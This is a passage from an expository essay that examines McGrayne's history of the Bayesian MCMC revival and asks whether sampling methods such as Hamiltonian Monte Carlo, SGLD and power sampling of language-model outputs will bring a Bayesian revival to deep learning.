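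McGrayne's claim about outsiders needs more revision. They may well have "poured into the field" in the 1990s, as she writes in Mètode, but physicists had already published the first algorithm, the Gemans had developed Gibbs sampling for images, and the design of BUGS had come from artificial intelligence. Statisticians such as Clayton and Spiegelhalter, who read outside their own subject, brought these ideas in before outsiders arrived in large numbers.

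### How fast was "overnight"?

Among statisticians who worked on Bayesian computation, the change really was quick. In June 1989 Smith described the general Gibbs sampler at a workshop in Sherbrooke, Québec. Robert and Casella were there and remember the audience's shock. In February 1991 Gelfand, Smith and Prem Goel held a three-day workshop at Ohio State University with 25 talks, on subjects including HIV, archaeology and gene mapping.

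In May 1992 the Royal Statistical Society devoted a meeting to MCMC. Its journal printed the four papers with 49 pages of discussion. That is long even for four papers, since Roberts (2024), in *Milestones in Computational Statistics*, puts the usual discussion of a paper read to the Society at three to five pages. Clifford opened the discussion by joking that one used to recognise Bayesians by their habit of meeting in isolated parts of Spain.

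But Bayesian statistics was growing before any of this. The 1987 Valencia meeting had 31 invited and 33 contributed papers, and the econometrician Arnold Zellner announced in its proceedings that a Bayesian era had emerged.

The profession as a whole moved more slowly. In 2015 Gelfand said that the use of Bayesian methods was still growing. Carlin, a prominent Bayesian, then told him that statisticians were "still largely frequentist in what they're doing", and gave the example of late-stage drug trials, for which regulators still wanted a significance test. Gelfand replied that scientists in other fields were comfortable with Bayesian thinking and that much of the challenge lay within statistics.

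Package downloads give a more recent idea of how far the methods have spread. Štrumbelj and colleagues counted them for 2022, using the most popular plotting package in each language as a yardstick:

| Language | Package | Downloads in 2022 | Share of plotting package's downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | PyStan (interface to Stan) | 30.4 million | 9% |
| R | RStan (interface to Stan) | 993,000 | 3% |
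| R | rjags (interface to JAGS, a BUGS clone) | 228,000 | 0.7% |

Stan is a newer Bayesian program that has largely replaced BUGS. Štrumbelj and colleagues warn that download counts don't measure the number of users, because automated systems download packages repeatedly and downloading some packages also downloads others. The counts do suggest that Bayesian software is now in routine use, but they can't show how quickly that happened. To judge the speed, we would want the Bayesian share of journal articles for every year from about 1980 to 2000. Without those figures, "almost overnight" is a fair description of the change among specialists but a doubtful one for everyone else.

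### Did Bayes win only because it worked?

Gelfand agrees with McGrayne about why people switched to Bayesian methods. Lindley had predicted that the twenty-first century would be Bayesian because he expected people to see that Bayesian reasoning was the natural way to do science. Gelfand thinks the prediction is coming true, but mainly because Bayesian methods could "handle problems that were previously inaccessible".

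The philosophical objection may also have lost some of its force because priors came to play a different part. In the random effects model, the school averages have a normal prior with variance σ_θ². This variance controls how far each estimate moves towards the overall mean, and nobody has to hold the prior as a personal belief about any particular school. For the earlier school, with 4 pupils averaging 2, an error variance of 4 and an overall mean of 0, the estimate is 0.2 if σ_θ² is 1/9, 1.0 if it is 1, and 1.8 if it is 9. The sampler estimates σ_θ² from the data of all the schools, although the user still has to choose a prior for it.

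A frequentist can accept much of this, because the spread of averages across schools is a frequency. Gelfand came to Bayesian statistics through empirical Bayes, which estimates the dial from the data and then treats the estimate as known. He had hoped it would be a compromise, but neither side liked it. A full Bayesian analysis also accounts for uncertainty about the dial, and MCMC made that routine.

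"Objective" priors also reduced the role of opinion. Robert and Casella remark that people who use Gibbs sampling frequently choose improper priors, whose total probability is infinite. An improper prior can't represent anyone's actual belief, so people choose one by a formal rule or to let the data dominate.

The Bayesians also compromised. Tanner and Wong recall that the more dogmatic Bayesians had thought Monte Carlo contrary to Bayesian principles. Its standard error describes how much an answer would vary across many repeated simulations, which is a frequentist idea. Bayesians now routinely report such errors.

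McGrayne is right that Bayesian methods won people over by being useful, without first winning the philosophical argument. But she separates the methods' usefulness too sharply from changes in what statisticians thought. Once they treated priors as part of a model that they could adjust and check, they could use Bayes' rule without accepting everything that Lindley's generation had believed about probability.

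### Millions of updates

In the Mètode article, McGrayne describes computers that "re-integrate" a starting belief millions of times whenever new data come in. This is a poor description of MCMC. In an ordinary MCMC run, all the data are there at the start and the posterior never changes. The computer may take millions of steps, but the early ones approach the posterior and each later one is another draw from it.

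Her description is closer to sequential updating, in which each posterior becomes the prior for the next update. The Palomares search worked this way, and so does her example of a driverless car, which updates its estimate of the road as sensor data arrive. A related simulation method, the particle filter, is designed for such problems. Suppose the hospital statistician has a table of 10,000 draws and then learns that the next patient at hospital 7 has died. The statistician gives rows in which that hospital's death rate is 4 percent twice the weight of rows in which it is 2 percent, and doesn't need to start again.

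After many updates, a few rows carry nearly all the weight. The program then has to resample the table, and it may add MCMC steps to restore variety. Robert and Casella date the landmark paper on particle filters to 1993. McGrayne's sentence therefore describes a real method, but not the one that set off the revival.

### How independent are the sources?

Much of the evidence for McGrayne's account comes from participants who know one another. Robert and Casella thank her for comments on their history, which came out the same year as her book. They also thank Gelfand, Smith and Spiegelhalter, whose work they describe. Robert later co-wrote Martin and colleagues' history and reviewed McGrayne's book for Chance. Carlin, who interviewed Gelfand, lost interest in his nearly finished thesis when Gelfand came back from Nottingham with the Gibbs sampler. When these sources agree with McGrayne, they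 may be repeating a story that the same circle has told for years.

Tanner and Wong are participants too, but they have a reason to disagree, since their 1987 paper gets more credit if the 1990 paper gets less. Yet they write that many mainstream statisticians took up MCMC after Gelfand and Smith published, which is better evidence for the date than Robert and Casella's memory of Sherbrooke. The 1987 proceedings and the 1991 workshop programme are better still, because they date from the time. They show that leading Bayesians weren't considering MCMC for general use in mid-1987, but were able to hold a three-day workshop on it by February 1991.

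## What does the revival imply for modern machine learning?

McGrayne gives plenty of examples of Bayes' rule in modern technology, but few of them depend on MCMC. In *Scientific American* she called the rule "the cornerstone of some of the most sophisticated robotics projects", and in *Mètode* she credited it with spam filtering, web search and machine translation. In *Bayes' Rule*, the summary of a talk at Microsoft, she wrote that it "pervades modern life". Whether these examples support her account of the revival depends on what the computer calculates in each.

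A simple spam filter counts words. *Book Report* (2012), a blog post about McGrayne's book, gives an example where 60 percent of email is spam, and the word "Best" appears in 3 of every 1,000 spam messages and 2 of every 1,000 others. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.003 = 0.0018 for spam and 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0008 for the rest, so a message containing "Best" is spam with probability 0.0018/0.0026, or 69 percent. The filter treats words as independent and multiplies in a factor for each one. Its normalising constant has two terms, as in the drug test.

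A driverless car updates its estimated position with each sensor reading. Suppose its map and recent movements put it 10 metres from a junction, with a variance of 4, and a sensor with a variance of 1 puts it at 12 metres. If the errors are normal, the precision-weighted average from the school example gives 11.6 metres, with a variance of 0.8. Harder versions of this problem may need a particle filter, but not necessarily a Markov chain.

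Statistical translation systems used Bayes' rule to split the problem into two parts. The probability of an English sentence given a French one is proportional to the probability of the French given the English, times the probability of the English on its own. The systems searched for the highest-scoring English sentence, so they could ignore the normalising constant. Google began replacing its statistical system with a neural network in 2016, a year after McGrayne's article. Search engines combine many methods, so it's hard to credit any one formula for web search.

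None of these claims is about language models or the risks of AI. McGrayne lists the 2011 Singularity Summit, the annual meeting of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, under *Talks and Articles*, but speaking there isn't evidence that she holds a view on either subject.

### Why MCMC struggles with large neural networks

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction through many simple calculations. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are its weights. Programmers usually train a network by gradient descent, in which the computer repeatedly works out how to change each weight to reduce the error on a small batch of examples, then changes all the weights slightly. This produces one good setting of the weights.

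A Bayesian would instead put a prior on the weights w, and average the predictions over their posterior given the data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, w_m),

where x is a new input, y is the answer, and w_1 to w_M are draws from the posterior. This is the same kind of integral that held up Bayesians before 1990. But people who train networks by gradient descent never have to compute it.

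Ordinary MCMC is poorly suited here, partly because there is so much data. Each accept-or-reject step in a Metropolis sampler compares the likelihood of all the data under two settings of the weights. With 50,000 photographs, each proposal takes a full pass through the data, whereas gradient descent with batches of 100 makes 500 updates in one pass.

Gibbs sampling is no better. BUGS could update one hospital with little computation because the terms for the other 17 dropped out, but changing one weight in a network can alter the prediction for every photograph. A straightforward sweep through a million weights would therefore take at least a million passes through the photographs.

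Having more unknowns also slows the chain. Betancourt (2017), in *The Convergence of Markov chain Monte Carlo Methods*, writes that simple Metropolis and Gibbs samplers become fragile or slow beyond about ten unknowns, or when the unknowns depend on one another in complicated ways. Ten is a rough figure, since Gibbs sampling can handle far more if they are only weakly related. For a Metropolis sampler on d independent standard normal unknowns, the best typical size for a proposed change in each is about 2.4/√d, which is 0.5 for 20 unknowns and 0.0024 for a million. With a million unknowns, the chain needs roughly a million steps to produce a nearly independent draw, and large language models have billions of weights.

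The posterior also has many separated regions. In a network with one layer of 50 hidden units, we can reorder the units without changing any prediction, so every good setting of the weights has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ equivalent copies. A chain can safely miss these copies, but it must reach the regions that fit the training data equally well and give different predictions for new inputs.

### Gradients, mini-batches and approximations

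Hamiltonian Monte Carlo replaces the random walk with long, directed moves. Betancourt traces it to physicists working on the theory of quarks in the 1980s, so people outside statistics contributed here too. The method treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose height, U(w) = −log[p(D | w) p(w)], is low where the posterior is high.

1. Give the particle a random momentum r, with one standard normal number for each weight.
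2. Simulate its motion in many small steps of size ε. Each step changes r by −(ε/2)∇U(w), then w by εr, then r by −(ε/2)∇U(w) again.
3. Let H = U(w) + ½Σr². Accept the final position with probability min{1, exp(H_old − H_new)}.

The normalising constant doesn't affect the gradient ∇U, because its logarithm doesn't depend on w. If the motion were simulated exactly, H would stay constant and the sampler would accept every proposal, however far the particle had travelled. Rejections come from errors in the simulation. Smaller steps reduce these errors, but each step needs the gradient over all the data.

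Stochastic-gradient sampling estimates the gradient from a small batch instead. The simplest version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), updates the weights by

w ← w + (ε/2)ĝ + √ε z,

where ĝ estimates the gradient of the log posterior and z is standard normal noise. Without the noise, this would be gradient descent. SGLD is cheap but biased, because it skips the accept-or-reject step and the batches add noise of their own. Suppose there is one unknown, its posterior is standard normal, and the error in ĝ has variance 10. With ε = 0.4, the chain settles at a variance of 2.2 when the right answer is 1. With ε = 0.004 it settles at 1.01, but it moves about a hundred times more slowly.

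Variational inference gives up sampling from the posterior and looks for the closest match within a family of simple distributions. For any candidate q,

log p(D) = {E_q[log p(D, w)] − E_q[log q(w)]} + KL(q ‖ posterior).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the posterior and is never negative, so the part in braces is a lower bound on log p(D). Because log p(D) is fixed, raising the bound brings q closer to the posterior. The computer can do this by gradient descent.

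Accuracy suffers if the family doesn't contain the posterior. The most common choice, mean-field variational inference, treats the weights as independent. For the two normal unknowns with correlation 0.99, which slowed Gibbs sampling, it gives each a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 1. Gibbs sampling would eventually converge to the right value, but more computing wouldn't improve the mean-field answer. Martin and colleagues therefore class variational inference as approximate, and methods whose error shrinks with more draws as exact.

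### What the posterior of a real network looks like

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether exact sampling is worthwhile. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of a realistic design, using 512 of Google's TPU chips, to learn what methods that need less computation were approximating. They didn't propose the approach for practical use.

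Their main test used a 20-layer network and 40,960 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Each draw took 70,248 gradient steps, and each step required a full pass through the data. Three chains of 290 draws each, including burn-in, therefore needed about 61 million passes, compared with 10,000 for their SGLD run.

They also tested the methods on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test photographs that other researchers had corrupted with noise, blur and similar effects. The ensemble in the table averages the predictions of 50 networks that they trained separately.

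| Method | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Accuracy, corrupted photographs | Same top answer as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between chains) |
| One network, gradient descent | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |

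Averaging over the posterior beat the single network by 6 points on ordinary photographs, but the ensemble got about four fifths of that gain and SGLD got nearly all of it. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to gradient descent, because it left out the altered copies of photographs that people normally add when training image networks. Izmailov and colleagues excluded these copies because they don't fit neatly into a likelihood.

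The case for Bayesian networks is weaker on corrupted photographs. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did no better than the single network and 8 points worse than SGLD, even though people often recommend Bayesian networks for unfamiliar inputs. This doesn't contradict Bayes' rule, because the posterior is only as good as the model, and this model assumed that new photographs would resemble the old ones.

Exact sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also did not give the best-calibrated probabilities. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence, for example, are right about 90 percent of the time. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was somewhat underconfident, and the single network was very overconfident. The ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated.

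Even 61 million passes didn't fully explore the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within them. The chains agreed well on about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities, but for some weights they clearly hadn't settled into the same distribution. This is less damaging than it sounds because predictions are what matter in practice, but it means Hamiltonian Monte Carlo provides a very good reference, not the exact posterior.

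The choice of prior, long a source of dispute, mattered little here. Three differently shaped priors for a network's weights gave accuracies between 86.3 and 86.9 percent on a collection of film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues think the network's design does more than the prior on its weights to determine which predictions are plausible before training.

Newer samplers have reduced the computing time. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) combines ordinary optimisation with a sampler that moves at constant energy, and this method runs up to ten times faster than a standard form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. But the paper also reports that sampling still takes considerably longer than ordinary training, even for small networks. The constant-energy sampler also needed gradients computed over all the data. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026)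 is an attempt to remove that limitation.

### Sampling a language model's outputs

MCMC has also been used with language models, to sample text rather than weights. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text x gives the text's probability, p(x). In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proposed using MCMC to draw answers from a distribution proportional to p(x)⁴. This favours texts that already have a high probability under the model, which on reasoning problems are more often correct.

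The usual way to favour likely text is to lower the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. A variant of Karan and Du's example shows how this differs from sharpening whole answers. In it, one possible answer starts with A and has probability 0.4, and two start with B and have probability 0.3 each. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and B a weight of 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162, so A is chosen 61 percent of the time. Sharpening only the first token gives A the same weight but B a weight of 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, so B is chosen 84 percent of the time, even though the most likely answer starts with A.

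Computing the normalising constant of p(x)⁴ would require summing over all possible texts, so Karan and Du use Hastings's version of the Metropolis algorithm. The program picks a random position in the text, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version. If it uses the model's ordinary probabilities to regenerate the text, a version half as likely as the old one has a (1/2)³ = 1/8 chance of acceptance. In practice, Karan and Du regenerate text using sharpened probabilities and build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with 10 MCMC steps per block. With this method, a typical answer to a mathematics problem requires generating nearly nine times as many tokens as usual.

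They compared the sampler with reinforcement learning, the standard further training that rewards a model for correct answers. These are the scores for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| MCMC | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

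It is impressive that a sampler can come this close without any training. But sampling at low temperature, which requires no extra computation, accounts for more than three quarters of the gain in mathematics.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later tested the sampler on three other models and found smaller gains. On the same mathematics problems, the sampler scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling, and reinforcement learning stayed about 10 points ahead. The ordinary sampling in this test already used a lowered temperature, which probably explains part of the smaller gain. On AIME, a harder mathematics contest, the sampler gave no consistent improvement. It also nearly doubled the share of responses with no final answer, from 12 to 22 percent.

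Slow mixing is a problem here too. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing positions uniformly is inefficient because only a few clusters of uncertain tokens make much difference, so they concentrate the moves there. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the Markov chain with a method from the particle-filter family. This method matched or beat the MCMC sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons and ran 7 to 40 times faster.

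Karan and Du use MCMC without Bayes' rule, as the physicists did in 1953. The model's weights stay fixed, and the distribution they sample from, p(x)⁴, isn't a posterior for anything unknown, so their work isn't a Bayesian revival.

### Will deep learning have its own Bayesian revival?

McGrayne's history invites the lesson that a sound idea can wait for computing power and then win. She makes no such forecast for neural networks in either article, but a reader might reasonably expect the Bayesian approach to take over there next. That expectation needs four premises:

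1. Averaging over the posterior gives better predictions than one setting of the weights.
2. The cost of computing is the main thing stopping people from doing it.
3. That cost will fall to a level that ordinary users will pay.
4. Nothing cheaper will provide most of the benefit first.

The case for a revival is strongest when data are scarce. Many settings of the weights then fit the data, so choosing one throws away a lot of information, and a full pass over the data takes little compute. Izmailov and colleagues also tested small networks on five regression problems, using a single chain with 90 draws after burn-in. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo usually beat the methods that need less compute, often by a wide margin. Good probabilities are also worth the extra compute when mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a hospital that sends uncertain scans to a specialist needs reliable confidence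 figures.

A Bayesian can also cite the ensemble's success as evidence for Bayesian methods. The ensemble's predictions were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than mean-field variational inference's were, although most people consider variational inference the more Bayesian method. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that ensembles do well partly because they approximate the posterior average. On that view, the revival has already begun among people who use ensembles without calling them Bayesian. But the ensemble also beat Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by 6 points on corrupted photographs, so being close to the posterior can't fully explain its success.

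Faster computers are less certain to make sampling practical than they were in 1990. The comparison of 18 hospitals had a fixed 20 unknowns, so faster computers eventually made it easy. In deep learning, people use faster computers to train larger networks, so the problem grows too. The computing time needed for sampling could also go to other uses, such as a bigger network or more training.

The biggest difference is that statisticians before Gibbs sampling often had no good way to fit a complicated hierarchical model, whereas neural networks already translate languages and solve contest mathematics without a posterior over their weights. A Bayesian method would have to improve on that performance, and ensembles and SGLD already offer much of the improvement with far less computation.

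History isn't clear evidence for a Bayesian revival either. Neural networks were also an old idea that many researchers dismissed until fast computers and large data sets made them useful. Someone who believes that sound ideas win once computers are fast enough could take this as a reason to expect neural networks to keep succeeding. A Bayesian revival seems likeliest in small scientific and medical models, where the posterior is practical to compute and overconfidence or underconfidence does real harm. There is little sign of one so far for the weights of large language models.
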